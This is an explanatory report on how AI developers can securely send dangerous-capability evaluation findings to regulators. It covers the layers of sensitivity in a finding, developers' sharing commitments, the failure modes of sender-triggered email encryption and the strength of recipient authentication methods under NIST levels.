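# Secure transmission of sensitive AI evaluation results between developers and regulators

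## What evaluation results are shared, and what could go wrong on the way?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. A company may run these dangerous-capability evaluations itself, or give outside researchers or a government institute access to the model. The result and its supporting material make up a dangerous-capability finding. These findings often have to be shared, because regulators need them to judge whether a company is managing its risks, and other developers want warning of what their own next model may be able to do.

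The sender of a finding can encrypt it, check who opens it and limit what the reader may do with it afterwards. Most of these measures also require the recipient to use an account, a code or a piece of software. When the recipient cannot or will not comply, the two sides tend to look for a less protected fallback. Developers and regulators have published little about how they transmit findings, so much of the evidence on what works comes from ordinary email and other regulated industries.

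### What an evaluation produces

The least sensitive part of a finding is the bare statement that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties, sets three tiers for biological and chemical risk. A model reaches the second tier if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats. A regulator can learn a good deal from a one-line message that a model has reached that tier, but the message would be almost useless to an attacker.

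Scores reveal somewhat more. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on an open model from Meta, gives biology and chemistry results pooled over repeated runs and concludes that the model performs at or below the level of comparable open models such as gpt-oss-120b. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of how far language models help novices with computer-based biology, also gives aggregate results and leaves out operational detail. It argues that hiding the capability altogether would leave biosecurity specialists unprepared for it. But scores alone are hard to check. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, says that many published reports contain too little on how the developer ran its tests and how the results shaped its judgement of the model. A regulator who wants to verify a claim will therefore ask for more than the public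 sees.

The shared material can also include the test tasks, some of which are public and others private. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for guarding them. Another party could train a model on the tasks and so build the capability they measure. A model trained on the tasks may also pass the test without being any safer, which makes the test worthless.

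Transcripts record word for word what testers asked and what the model answered. If the model helped with something dangerous, the transcript contains that help. Not every biology transcript is this hazardous. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers often measure how much a model helps with harmless procedures that resemble dangerous ones, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, because work on real weapons tasks could breach national security law or the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions.

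The most sensitive layer is usually the elicitation method, meaning whatever the testers did to draw the capability out of the model, such as using particular prompts, extra training or a specially assembled dataset. Shevlane and colleagues warned that bad actors could use the same techniques on similar models, especially techniques that took expert knowledge or long experimentation to find. Someone who steals the method may be able to produce new answers on demand, even from a different model, while a stolen transcript contains only one set of answers. But losing a transcript that contains a working laboratory protocol would be worse than losing a widely known prompting trick.

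### Two harms of a leak

A leaked finding can help an attacker or expose a company's commercial secrets, and the two harms call for different precautions. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) examined what the British and American AI Safety Institutes (both since renamed), government bodies that test AI models, should share with their counterparts abroad. Thurnherr considered the two harms separately, asking whether each kind of information contains sensitive proprietary material and whether it could advance AI capabilities or raise national security risks if it leaked.

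The answers do not follow the order above. Thurnherr put detailed evaluation methods, including techniques for eliciting dangerous capabilities, in a grey area to be decided case by case. Test results for an unreleased model went into the most restricted group if the institute would share them before release, and into the grey area if it would wait until afterwards. Timing matters because news about an unreleased model is less valuable to a competitor once the model comes out. An elicitation method remains as useful to an attacker after release, and may become more useful, because the attacker can now use the model. Protection that lasts only a few weeks may therefore be enough for a trade secret but inadequate for a transcript.

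The commercial harm also undermines safety. Where the law does not require disclosure, a company whose secrets have been mishandled can stop sharing, and Thurnherr pointed out that a government institute may not know what to ask for.

Shevlane and colleagues went further, arguing that sharing can do damage even when every recipient is legitimate. One of their concerns is the spread of dangerous capabilities. A result can show that a new offensive technology is feasible, and that knowledge alone might draw money into weapons programmes. They cited the remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. On this view, even a threshold statement can do harm, although it contains no method.

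The other part concerns competition. Dangerous capabilities tend to rise with a model's general ability, so a developer that reads a rival's results may learn that it is falling behind and may cut its safety work to catch up. For reports between developers, they sketched a narrow policy in which a developer promptly tells others about unexpected alignment problems (cases where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend), reports a dangerous capability only when it passes a high threshold, and withholds other results until release.

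This argument rests on incentives and analogy, not on an observed leak. The same paper recommends that developers report worrying results to regulators and to one another, and calls such reporting vital for keeping others from training risky systems. The argument therefore supports matching the detail to the recipient rather than withholding results. A competitor may need only the threshold statement, but a regulator who has to decide whether that statement is true needs the tasks, the transcripts and some account of the method, which are the materials that most need protection in transit.

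### What developers promise to share

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation organisation METR. A safety framework describes how a company tests for severe risks and what it will do about them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria, one of which covers sharing information with governments and other developers. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90% on that criterion, Amazon 75%, Google DeepMind 50% and OpenAI 10%. Seven of the twelve scored 25% or less. These scores measure how firm and specific each written commitment is, and a company may well share more or less than it has committed to in writing.

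Much of the variation between companies' commitments lies in the verbs they use. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that tracks AI companies' safety practices, quotes Google DeepMind's commitment in its framework to "aim to share relevant information" with appropriate authorities once a model reaches a critical capability level that poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Under this wording, the company need not share anything if it believes its safeguards have dealt with the risk. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI also weakened its wording between two versions of its framework in 2025, from a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately to a statement that it "may notify" them.

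Two of the scores are based on texts that have changed or soon will. Anthropic earned its 90% partly for a promise to tell a US government entity when a model needed stronger protection than the company's then-standard safeguards. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 contains no such promise. For models that could stand in for scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons, the company commits to identifying the most worrying threat pathways and sharing them with policymakers, along with policy recommendations. A threat pathway describes how an attack could proceed, so it is more detailed and more dangerous than a notice. OpenAI was preparing another version of its main safety framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

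The frameworks offer little on the security of the sharing itself. Google DeepMind attaches a general condition of confidentiality and security. xAI says it may provide unredacted versions of its publications, but only to government agencies and to outside testers it has vetted. Anthropic lets external reviewers see its risk reports nearly in full, requires them to keep confidential material to themselves, and rules out redacting a passage merely to reduce the risk of a leak. OpenAI's framework lists encryption in storage and in transit, multi-factor authentication and detailed logging for model weights, the files that hold a trained model, but its chapter on reporting has no such list for the reports.

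Developers also share findings outside any framework. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body of AI developers, describes voluntary briefings in which a company tells an agency about a new capability or preliminary results from red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. These exchanges may be informal and continuous, and both sides agree on their scope. This probably makes them useful, but the arrangement doesn't set a channel in advance. Legal reporting duties in the EU and California apply in addition to all these arrangements.

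### A Friday evening, and seven ways to lose a document

The following invented case will test the protections. At six o'clock on a Friday evening, a developer's safety team finishes writing up a biology finding on a model due for release the following week. The first page of the 40-page document contains the conclusion that the model has crossed a threshold, the next few contain scores, and the rest contain sample tasks, transcripts and a description of how the testers got the model to answer. The regulator must have the document that evening. The developer has the email address of one official, who has already left the office and has only a phone. The developer and the official have never exchanged an encrypted message.

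All five layers of sensitivity sit in that one file, so the file needs the protection that its worst page needs, unless somebody takes the time to split it. It can go astray in seven ways:

- Interception. Someone who can watch the network reads the message as it passes between mail servers.
- Wrong address. The sender's mail program completes the official's name with the address of a namesake, and nobody notices until Monday.
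- An impostor as recipient. A stranger poses as the official, perhaps from an address one letter off the real one, and asks for the file or opens it with a stolen password.
- An impostor as sender. The official receives a false finding in the developer's name, or a false notice that a secure message is waiting, with a link to a page that collects passwords.
- A compromised mailbox. An attacker has been inside the regulator's or the developer's email for some time and reads whatever arrives there, along with everything already in the archive.
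- An insider. Somebody with legitimate access copies the file, forwards it or opens it out of curiosity.
- Compelled disclosure. A court, a legislature or a freedom-of-information request obliges whoever holds a readable copy to hand it over, and the holder may be the email provider.

When people think of encryption, they usually picture interception. In the other six cases, the message may arrive without any problem in transmission.

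### Keys, certificates and the two kinds of check

Encryption scrambles a file with the help of a key, a long number without which nobody can practicably restore the text. If both sides use the same key, they must first find a safe way to exchange it, which is awkward on a Friday evening between strangers. Public-key encryption avoids that step with a pair of keys. The official gives the public key to anyone who wants it and keeps the private key secret. The developer encrypts the file with the official's public key, and only the matching private key can undo it. (In practice the software encrypts the file with a fresh one-off key and then uses the public key on that, because it is faster.)

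A developer can also use a key pair to sign a file. The developer's software computes a signature from the file and the developer's private key, and the official's software checks it using the developer's public key. If someone else has altered the file or written it in the developer's name, the check fails.

Both uses depend on having the right public key. If an impostor persuades the developer to accept his key as the official's, the developer will encrypt the finding so that only the impostor can read it. A certificate guards against this. It is a file signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that both sides trust, to confirm that a given public key belongs to a named person or body. A certificate is only as reliable as the authority's check on who requested it.

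Where encryption begins and ends matters as much as its strength. The Friday message passes from the sender's computer to the developer's mail server, then to the regulator's mail server and the official's phone. Transport encryption protects it as it travels between these machines. Each server decrypts the message on arrival and can read what it stores, so an attacker with access to the mailbox can read it too, and a mail provider can hand it over under a court order. With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device encrypts the file and only the official's device can decrypt it. The servers store the encrypted file, although the sender, recipient and time generally remain visible to them. However, the regulator's server cannot scan the attachment for malicious software, and an official who loses the private key can no longer open the file.

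End-to-end encryption does not protect a document from a recipient who should not have it. Two further checks, authentication and authorisation, address this risk. Authentication establishes who someone is. Recipient authentication checks that the person opening the finding is really the official, usually with a password or a one-time code. Authorisation determines what that person may do, for instance read the scores but not the transcripts, or read everything but forward nothing. Access controls are the software settings and office procedures that enforce these permissions. The strictest common rule is need-to-know, under which only people whose task requires a document may see it.

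An insider passes every authentication check because he is who he claims to be, so only authorisation can stop him. In July 2026 Anthropic tightened its rule on who receives its fully unredacted risk reports, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. Previously, everyone on staff with regular clearance was supposed to receive them. The new rule requires that at least 200 employees receive them, while the rest of the regular-clearance staff get a version with minimal redactions. The minimum is meant to ensure that enough people can object if the public version hides too much, but it also means that hundreds of people can still open the unredacted reports.

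## How does encryption that the sender switches on work?

In the Friday case, the developer has no public key for the official, so it cannot encrypt the file for that person alone. Many organisations use sender-triggered encryption to write to strangers. A message goes out as ordinary email unless the sender types a keyword, presses a button or picks a label to encrypt it. To read an encrypted message, the recipient needs only a web browser and a way to prove who they are. The documented examples come from US government offices, not from AI developers.

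### From keyword to notice

The developer's safety lead attaches the 40 pages, enters the official's address and adds the keyword to the subject line. The message goes to the developer's mail server and then to its mail gateway, the last machine that outgoing mail passes through before the internet. The gateway checks the subject line for the keyword. If the keyword is missing, the message goes out as ordinary email, with transport encryption at most.

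If the gateway finds the keyword, it encrypts the message. Cisco says its service does this by creating an encryption key and wrapping the message in an HTML envelope, a file that opens in a web browser. The recipient gets the envelope by email, clicks a link and passes an identity check, and the service then supplies the key. Customers can also have the service store the message for a time. Other systems use portal delivery, in which the message stays on a server and the recipient gets only a notice with a link.

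Because the service holds the key, the sender keeps some control over a message after sending it. Cisco's customers get a receipt within seconds of the recipient obtaining the key. They can also set an expiry date, or recall a message by making its key expire, although recall achieves little once the recipient has copied the text. The encryption is not end-to-end, because the service holds the key and the gateway handles the readable message before encrypting it. When the service stores both the message and the key, a break-in or a court order to the operator could expose the finding.

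### What the instructions leave to the sender

The State of Iowa encrypts staff emails in two ways. Software scans the subject line, body and attachments of every email and encrypts those that match the state's policies. For anything else, the sender types "gSecureMail" or "SecureMail" in the subject line, in capitals or lower case. The instructions make senders who use the keyword responsible for identifying sensitive information. If they miss sensitive information in a document, the scan still encrypts the email, but only if the document contains something that the policies cover.

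The US Postal Service (USPS) was stricter about form when it introduced its keyword, "#sensitive#", which must have no spaces between the hash marks and the word. According to the notice to staff, a message sent without following the instructions will go out unprotected or be blocked. Going out unprotected is worse, because the sender may never notice the leak.

The USPS keyword works only on mail going outside the organisation, so it does not encrypt documents that colleagues email to each other. An outside recipient has to create a passphrase on a portal and has 30 days to collect the message. A regulator that needs the finding for longer must save a copy elsewhere.

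The tag that triggers encryption differs between offices. The Missouri Department of Social Services' *E-MAIL ENCRYPTION* allows "[encrypt]" anywhere in the subject line, but the tag works only if the agency uses a particular gateway, the sender has a licence and the recipient is outside the sender's email system. The Wisconsin Department of Revenue requires "[Send Secure]" at the start of the subject line. Its staff can press a button to add the tag, but pressing it again turns encryption off. People who change jobs have to learn a new trigger, because their old one may not work.

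### How a finding gets out unprotected

The simplest failure is a forgotten or misspelt keyword. A gateway that looks only for the keyword cannot distinguish a sensitive finding sent without it from a routine email, so it gives no warning.

Trained people often fail to encrypt sensitive email. TIGTA's *Employees Sometimes Did Not Adhere to E-mail Policies* (2016), an audit of the US tax agency, the IRS, by its inspector general, examined the email that a random sample of 80 employees in one division sent during four weeks of 2015. Staff had a tool for encrypting internal messages and were required to use it for taxpayer data, but 32 of the 80 sent such data to colleagues unencrypted, in 275 messages. Another 51 unencrypted messages took taxpayer or employee data outside the agency, although the rules banned emailing taxpayer data outside without special approval.

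The damage was probably limited. The auditors rated the internal messages as less risky because they stayed behind the agency's firewall. According to Accounting Today, the division's head pointed out in reply that the audit had found no case of unencrypted personal data reaching an unintended recipient.

A court case revealed a more recent lapse at the US Treasury. According to Fortune (2025), Marko Elez, a staffer for the Department of Government Efficiency, broke Treasury policy by emailing a spreadsheet of unencrypted personal data to two other officials. CyberScoop reported that the recipients were at another agency, the General Services Administration. The policy prohibited the email, but no software stopped it.

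Police radio is a close analogy. Many US law enforcement agencies use P25, a digital radio system in which the user turns encryption on and off with a switch. Blaze, Clark and colleagues (2011) reported in *P25 Security Mitigation Guide* that they intercepted thousands of transmissions a day that the speakers wrongly believed were encrypted. One of the researchers, quoted in Nextgov's *Encrypted Federal Radios Can Be as Revealing as Police Scanners* (2013), estimated that each city had 20 to 30 minutes of highly sensitive traffic a day, which included details that could identify undercover agents and informants.

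About half of these transmissions happened because a switch was in the wrong position. The other half happened because keys were missing or expired, which forced a whole group to talk without encryption so that one member could take part. According to an InfoconDB (2019) listing for a later talk about the research, federal systems still carried plenty of sensitive unencrypted traffic eight years later.

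Even when the sender types the keyword correctly, many systems do not encrypt the subject line. In the IRS audit, 29 of the unencrypted messages had taxpayer data in the subject line, where encryption would not have hidden it. A safety lead who writes "Model crosses biology threshold #sensitive#" may have revealed the finding. Unless the gateway removes the keyword, anyone watching can also use it to identify which messages are worth stealing.

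The finding is also unprotected before it reaches the gateway, which encrypts only the outgoing copy. Readable copies stay on the sender's computer, in the sent-mail folder and on the developer's mail server.

Replies are another weak point. USPS lets the recipient answer inside the portal, which keeps the exchange protected. But an official who pastes a paragraph from the transcripts into a new email sends it through the regulator's own gateway, which has a different keyword or none. The developer may not notice that the reply was unprotected, because it looks the same as a protected one. The radios had the same defect. A radio set to transmit unencrypted still received encrypted calls, so the conversation sounded normal to everyone.

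Encryption does not protect a message sent to the wrong address. If the mail program fills in the address of someone with the same name as the official, the gateway encrypts the finding and sends that person a link. They can then open it by signing in as the owner of that address. The developer may first learn of the mistake from a read receipt, and by then it is probably too late to recall the message.

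### Forty messages

Even if senders rarely forget to switch on encryption, a long exchange is likely to include an unprotected message. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer and a regulator exchange 40 sensitive messages about one model, and that the sender triggers encryption correctly 98% of the time. If each message is independent of the others, the chance that all 40 are protected is 0.98 to the 40th power, or about 45%. On average, 0.8 messages per exchange would go out unencrypted. To raise the chance of a fully protected exchange to 95%, senders would have to get about 99.87% of messages right, which is roughly one mistake in 780.

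The IRS audit estimated that 3.9% of the division's emails broke at least one rule, but that figure can't replace the invented rate because it includes emails with nothing sensitive in them.

The audit casts doubt on the assumption that lapses are independent. Of the 32 employees who sent unencrypted data to colleagues, 20 did so no more than five times, while three sent between 31 and 44 such messages each, at least a third of the 275 messages. When lapses cluster like this, more exchanges will be free of mistakes than calculated, but a careless sender may expose almost all of an exchange.

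### Can a better screen prevent mistakes?

Researchers at Brigham Young University built Private Webmail, or Pwm, a tool that adds encryption to Gmail. In the first studies, the tool encrypted and sent a message in one step, so quickly that many participants doubted it had done anything or were unsure who could read the message. About a tenth of participants accidentally sent sensitive text unencrypted and realised it just afterwards. People who used a different program, which displayed the encrypted text before sending, made fewer mistakes. But the programs differed in other ways too, so the extra step may not have been the reason.

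Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2016), in *Private Webmail 2.0*, redesigned the tool and tested that explanation. The new version put the choice to encrypt at the top of the screen, before the user began typing, and relabelled Gmail's ordinary button "Send unencrypted". It also paused for three-quarters of a second per recipient to show whose copy it was encrypting. The researchers randomly assigned 27 people to an automatic variant, in which one click encrypted and sent the message, and 24 to a manual variant, in which they clicked once to encrypt, saw the scrambled text, and clicked again to send.

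Each of the 51 participants completed six tasks, such as sending a Social Security number to a supposed employer. On a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, the automatic variant scored 79.1 and the manual one 81.1, a difference well within what chance could produce. Participants sent sensitive information unencrypted in six of the 306 tasks, or 2%. Three of these mistakes happened before the person had seen any difference between the variants. Of the other three, one was in the automatic group and two were in the manual group. Ruoti and colleagues concluded that manual encryption had no effect on usability or security.

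The conclusion about usability is fairly solid because the groups were large enough to reveal a sizeable difference in scores. The conclusion about security is much weaker. The researchers calculated that they would have needed 387 people in each group to detect even a ten-point difference in error rates.

The improvement over the first version is also hard to judge. The paper compares mistakes in 2% of tasks with a rate of about 10% in the earlier work, but elsewhere it describes that 10% as a share of users. If six different people made the six mistakes in the new study, about 12% of its participants made a mistake.

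Both groups in the study had to switch encryption on themselves, so it did not compare sender-triggered encryption with the alternatives, although the word "automatic" might suggest that it did. Two of the tasks tested whether participants would remember to encrypt without a reminder, and they forgot in only one of 102 attempts. But they had just spent several minutes on tasks that told them to encrypt. Most were undergraduates using the tool for the first time, with invented data and a researcher in the room.

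The results show that beginners can understand a well-designed screen, but they are little evidence of how a safety team would act when it is in a hurry and has used the same button for two years. The IRS audit is better evidence on that point because it covered trained staff doing ordinary work. The "Send unencrypted" label would still be worth copying, because it takes almost no effort to add and puts the warning where the mistake happens.

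### Taking the decision away from the sender

An organisation can also encrypt messages without relying on the sender to remember. With rule-triggered encryption, software encrypts a message because of its content, its address or an agreement between the two sides. Always-on encryption applies to everything sent through a particular account or channel.

| | Who decides | What it misses | What it encrypts needlessly |
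|---|---|---|---|
| Sender-triggered | The sender, for each message | Anything the sender forgets, mistypes or misjudges | Little, unless the sender is overcautious |
| Rule-triggered | Whoever writes the rule | Sensitive material that matches no rule | Harmless messages that happen to match |
| Always-on | Whoever sets up the channel | Anything people send by another route | All routine messages on the channel |

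Content rules work best on data with a fixed format. The *Secure Messaging FAQ* from Illinois's technology department (DoIT) tells staff to type "#secure#", but a Social Security number in the text or an attachment triggers encryption even if they forget. Partway through the period covered by the audit, the IRS introduced software that blocked unencrypted Social Security numbers in outgoing mail. Of the 51 external messages the auditors found, 28 went out after that date. The software let those 28 through because they contained no Social Security numbers, though they did contain taxpayers' names and details of their returns.

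Dangerous-capability findings have no fixed format, so it is hard to write a rule that detects them. A rule that looked for the names of pathogens would flag newsletters and miss a transcript in which the tester used a code name. A developer could have its evaluation software add a marker to every finding for the gateway to recognise, but the marker would be lost if somebody pasted a paragraph into a new message. Rules therefore work better as a backup than as the only protection. Indiana University's *If you receive a Message Encryption Notification* describes a system that uses them as a backup. It tells senders when it has encrypted a message for them and advises them to use the keyword next time.

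Rules based on the recipient's address do not depend on recognising a message's content. The Tennessee Department of Children's Services describes forced transport encryption for entire outside domains, which covers every message to those organisations whatever the sender types. Two organisations can also agree in advance on something stronger than transport encryption, as in the European Commission's platform for model reports.

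Both groups of investigators who studied trained staff recommended taking the choice away from them. TIGTA advised the IRS to consider encrypting all email by default for employees who routinely handle taxpayer data. The setting would also alert senders when a recipient could not receive encrypted mail. Blaze and colleagues told agencies to disable the encryption switch and give each radio two channels, one always encrypted and one never encrypted, labeled accordingly. They also suggested preventing users on one channel from hearing those on the other, so that people would notice a mistake at once. They acknowledged that in an emergency an officer without the right key may find it harder to reach the others.

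The email equivalent would be a dedicated account that the safety team uses to write to regulators and that can send only encrypted mail. Encrypting all of a company's email would be wasteful, because every outside recipient would have to sign in even to read a meeting invitation. But most messages between a safety team and a regulator are likely to be sensitive, so little of the dedicated account's encryption would be unnecessary.

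### When the encryption itself is weak

A message can pass every step correctly and still be poorly protected. *Flaw in Microsoft Office 365 Message Encryption could expose email contents* (2022), a press release from the Finnish security company WithSecure, announced a weakness in a product that organisations use to send encrypted email internally and externally.

Microsoft Office 365 Message Encryption used a method called electronic codebook, or ECB, which cuts a message into short blocks and encrypts each one separately. Identical blocks produce identical encrypted blocks, so the pattern of repetition stays visible. WithSecure's *Microsoft Office 365 Message Encryption Insecure Mode of Operation* illustrates this with an encrypted picture whose subject is still easy to recognise.

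An attacker can exploit the weakness without a key, but needs a large collection of messages, such as a copied mail archive, in which to compare repeated blocks. Evaluation reports could be especially exposed because developers tend to reuse templates and standard test questions. WithSecure offered only one partial remedy, a setting on some of the more expensive plans that sends outside recipients a portal link instead of the encrypted attachment.

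Microsoft paid the company a $5,000 reward for the report in January 2022 but later declined to change the code. The Record's *Microsoft disputes report on Office 365 Message encryption issue* paraphrases a spokesperson as saying the feature was meant to prevent accidental misuse and was not a security boundary. Outside experts disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Mike Parkin of the security firm Vulcan Cyber thought most businesses would be unaffected unless they regularly sent highly sensitive, time-sensitive information this way. An unreleased model's biology results are much like the information he described.

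Microsoft replaced the method the following year. In *Encryption algorithm changes in Microsoft Purview Information Protection*, Moser (2023) announced a move to cipher block chaining, in which the encryption of each block depends on the one before, so repetitions in the original no longer show in the encrypted version. Moser, writing for Microsoft, presented the change as a modernisation made possible by the retirement of Office 2010. Microsoft says the new method was the default for emails and documents in its Microsoft 365 apps by October 2023.

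To get the new default, organisations running their own Exchange mail servers had to install an update and adjust their settings. The versions of Office sold for a one-off payment, from Office 2013 to Office 2021, kept using the old method unless an administrator changed it. The new default also applied only to files that users protected or updated after the switch, so messages sent earlier keep the weaker encryption in every archive, including any that an attacker has already copied.

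## How does a recipient prove who they are?

After the gateway encrypts the Friday finding, the service has to check that whoever follows the link to read it is the official. It can require mailbox access, a password, a code or a key. Stronger methods generally demand more of the recipient.

### Links, codes and passwords that depend on the mailbox

The simplest notice contains a link that opens the message for anyone who clicks it. Clicking proves only that the person has the link, so anyone who is forwarded the notice can read the finding.

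Many services add a one-time code. Lacombe's *How does the new encryption look like under normal usage?* describes such a system from the email security company Vircom. The recipient gets a notice with a code, opens the portal and types it in. To read the message again, they follow the link in the original notice and get a new code.

The code goes to the same mailbox as the notice, so it proves only that the recipient can read that mailbox, not who they are. An attacker who is already reading the official's email can follow the link and type in the code, and so can someone with the same name who received the notice by mistake.

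An emailed code still offers some protection. Someone who steals an old copy of the mail archive finds only expired codes. Whatever protects the mailbox also protects the code, so the code is more secure if the regulator's staff need a hardware key to read their email.

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, forbids sending codes of this kind by email. A password alone may be enough to open the mailbox, someone may intercept the message in transit, and an attacker can reroute it by tampering with the internet's address system. The guidelines still allow emailed codes for confirming that an address is valid, which is roughly what these codes do.

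A portal password often depends on the security of the official's mailbox, even though the official chooses it and it never appears in an email. Sophos' *Portal Encryption* describes how the security company creates an account for each new recipient, who activates it through an email. Every later notice contains a link for recovering a forgotten password. If recovery requires only access to the mailbox, an intruder there can set a new password, though the official may notice that the old one has stopped working.

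### Passphrases and codes that take another route

The developer could encrypt the file with a passphrase and give the official the passphrase by phone. Someone who has broken into the official's mailbox would not hear it, nor would a person with the same name who received the file by mistake. The method depends on having the right phone number, because a number copied from an email may belong to an impostor. The developer has never spoken to the official, so they could not detect an impostor by voice.

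The passphrase also has to be long. A website can lock an account after too many wrong guesses, but someone with a copy of the encrypted file can keep guessing on their own computer indefinitely.

Another option is a password combined with a code on a second device. The code may arrive by text message, or an app may compute it from a secret it shares with the portal, usually together with the time. The portal computes the code the same way. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* allows at most 100 wrong attempts in a row, so someone guessing at random has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a six-digit code.

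Phishing through a false sign-in page is a bigger danger than guessing. The attacker copies the portal's sign-in page and sends the official a fake notice that links to the copy. When the official types the password and the code into the copy, the attacker's software enters both on the real portal before the code expires. NIST does not count any method as phishing-resistant if the user types in a code, because nothing ties the code to the session in which the user meant to enter it.

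Text messages and phone calls have a further weakness: an attacker may be able to move the official's number to another SIM card. They are the only method that NIST currently classes as "restricted", which means an organisation that uses them has to offer an alternative and plan for when they are no longer acceptable. NIST has also stopped accepting systems in which the user only has to approve a request on a phone, because attackers had sent people so many requests that some approved one to make the requests stop.

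On Friday the official has only a phone, so the code would arrive on the same device that shows the email. NIST permits this if the phone keeps the two channels separate, but a thief with the unlocked phone would have both the email and the code.

### Employer accounts, passkeys and certificates

When an official signs in through their employer's account, a button on the portal takes them to the regulator's sign-in page. The regulator's system checks the official in its usual way and sends the portal a signed statement that the account is genuine. The developer can therefore rely on the regulator to identify its own staff. But the check is no stronger than the regulator's sign-in system, and an intruder who controls it can issue a valid statement for any account.

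NIST grades these arrangements on a separate scale of three levels. The upper two require the organisations to have an agreement in place beforehand, and each statement is valid for only one service. At the top level, the user must also prove possession of a key or another registered means of sign-in, so a stolen statement is not enough to sign in. A developer and a regulator with no existing agreement could not set up either of the upper two levels at short notice.

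A passkey is a private key that a phone or computer creates for one website. When the official signs in, the portal sends a new random number. The official unlocks the key with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device uses it to sign the number. The portal stores only the matching public key, so anyone who steals the portal's records cannot use them to sign in. Because the passkey is tied to the real site's domain name, it does not work on a copy of the site, even if the official is fooled.

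A hardware key works the same way, but the private key cannot leave the small device that holds it. Many passkeys sync through a cloud account to all their owner's devices, so an attacker who takes over that account may get a copy. Neither method stops malicious software on the official's computer from reading the finding after sign-in.

A personal certificate ties the official's public key to a name. US federal staff have certificates on smart cards called PIV cards. When an official signs in with one, the card signs details of that connection, so an attacker cannot relay the signature over a different connection. This protection works even if the attacker has obtained a false certificate for the real website.

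The official can also use a personal certificate to receive end-to-end encrypted email without signing in. But a thief may steal the private key, or an impostor may trick a certificate authority into issuing a certificate in the official's name. Shi (2023), in *Developing a fallback decryption method for Postguard*, cites the incident at the certificate authority DigiNotar as an example of such trickery and says it caused significant damage.

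### Which methods meet which NIST level?

NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* set three levels of confidence that the person signing in controls the password, device or key registered to the account:

- AAL1 gives basic confidence. One factor is enough, such as a password, which must have at least 15 characters if it is the only check.
- AAL2 gives high confidence. It takes two factors, such as a password and a device, and the service must offer at least one phishing-resistant option.
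- AAL3 gives very high confidence. It takes a phishing-resistant key in hardware that prevents copying, together with a PIN, password or fingerprint. This rules out synced passkeys.

The table lists the eight methods roughly from weakest to strongest. The last column gives the highest of these levels each method can reach if it also meets NIST's technical requirements.

| Method | What the recipient does | What it proves | Attack it leaves open | Highest NIST level |
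|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare link | Clicks the link | Has the link | Forwarded or stolen notice | None |
| Code to the same mailbox | Types the emailed code | Can read the mailbox | Mailbox intruder, wrong address | None |
| Portal password | Types the password | Knows the password or can reset it | False sign-in page, reset by email | AAL1 |
| Passphrase agreed by phone | Types the passphrase | Took the call or learned the passphrase | Wrong phone number, unlimited guessing | AAL1, if a website checks it |
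| Code on a second device | Types a password and the code | Knows the password and has the device | Relay through a false page, hijacked phone number | AAL2 |
| Employer's account | Signs in on the employer's page | Has an account the employer vouches for | Weak sign-in or an intruder at the employer | Same as the employer's sign-in |
| Passkey or hardware key | Unlocks the key with a PIN or fingerprint | Has the registered key | Malicious software, stolen cloud account if synced | AAL2 if synced, AAL3 in hardware |
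| Personal certificate | Unlocks the private key | Has the key tied to a name | False certificate, stolen key | AAL2 in software, AAL3 on a smart card |

A portal is only as secure as its weakest sign-in method. If it accepts a hardware key but lets users who have lost theirs sign in with an emailed code, an attacker will target the code.

NIST wrote the levels for US federal agencies, excluding national security systems, and says private organisations may adopt them too. Federal agencies must use at least AAL2 when they make personal information available online. A transcript containing a working laboratory protocol could do far more harm than most personal records, so AAL2 looks like a sensible minimum for a full finding, with AAL3 for the most dangerous parts.

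Agencies must also require staff to use phishing-resistant sign-in for federal information systems. That rule should cover a federal official's work mailbox. But a portal that the developer rents from a vendor is not a federal system, and the vendor may ask the official only for an emailed code.

### Portals and end-to-end encryption

Even the strongest sign-in has limited value if the finding is stored on a portal, because the portal's operator holds both the message and the decryption keys. The operator's server enforces authentication, so an administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's rights, can change or bypass the check without the official's hardware key.

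With end-to-end encryption, an official proves who they are by holding the private key that decrypts the file. No server decides who may read it, so nobody can waive the check or tighten it later. A portal, by contrast, can record each opening, block an account or require a stronger sign-in after an alarm. If a thief copies the private key, the developer and the official may both fail to notice, and the copy will decrypt every file that anyone has encrypted with the matching public key.

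Some products combine strong encryption with a weak check on the recipient. Google's *Learn about Gmail Client-side encryption* describes a feature that encrypts a message in the sender's browser before it reaches Google's storage. Customers with the Assured Controls option can send what Google calls end-to-end encrypted email to anyone. An outside recipient may have to create a guest account and verify their address with a code sent to the same mailbox as the invitation. Some recipients also have to log in to a third-party service. If that service accepts the guest account without a further check, somebody who has broken into the mailbox could set up the account before the intended recipient does and read the message.

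### How does the sender know whose account or key it is?

Every method so far shows that the person opening the finding controls a particular mailbox, account or key. The developer still has to know that the mailbox, account or key belongs to the official responsible. Linking it to that official is called enrolment. An impostor who gets through enrolment will pass every later check, even at AAL3.

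NIST treats this problem separately, as identity proofing, which also has three levels. Under NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements*, a service at the lowest level must collect at least one piece of identity evidence and one government identifier. This evidence links the account to a named person, but a passport does not show whether that person handles biology findings for the regulator. Only the regulator can confirm that, for example by publishing a contact on its website or answering a call to its main number.

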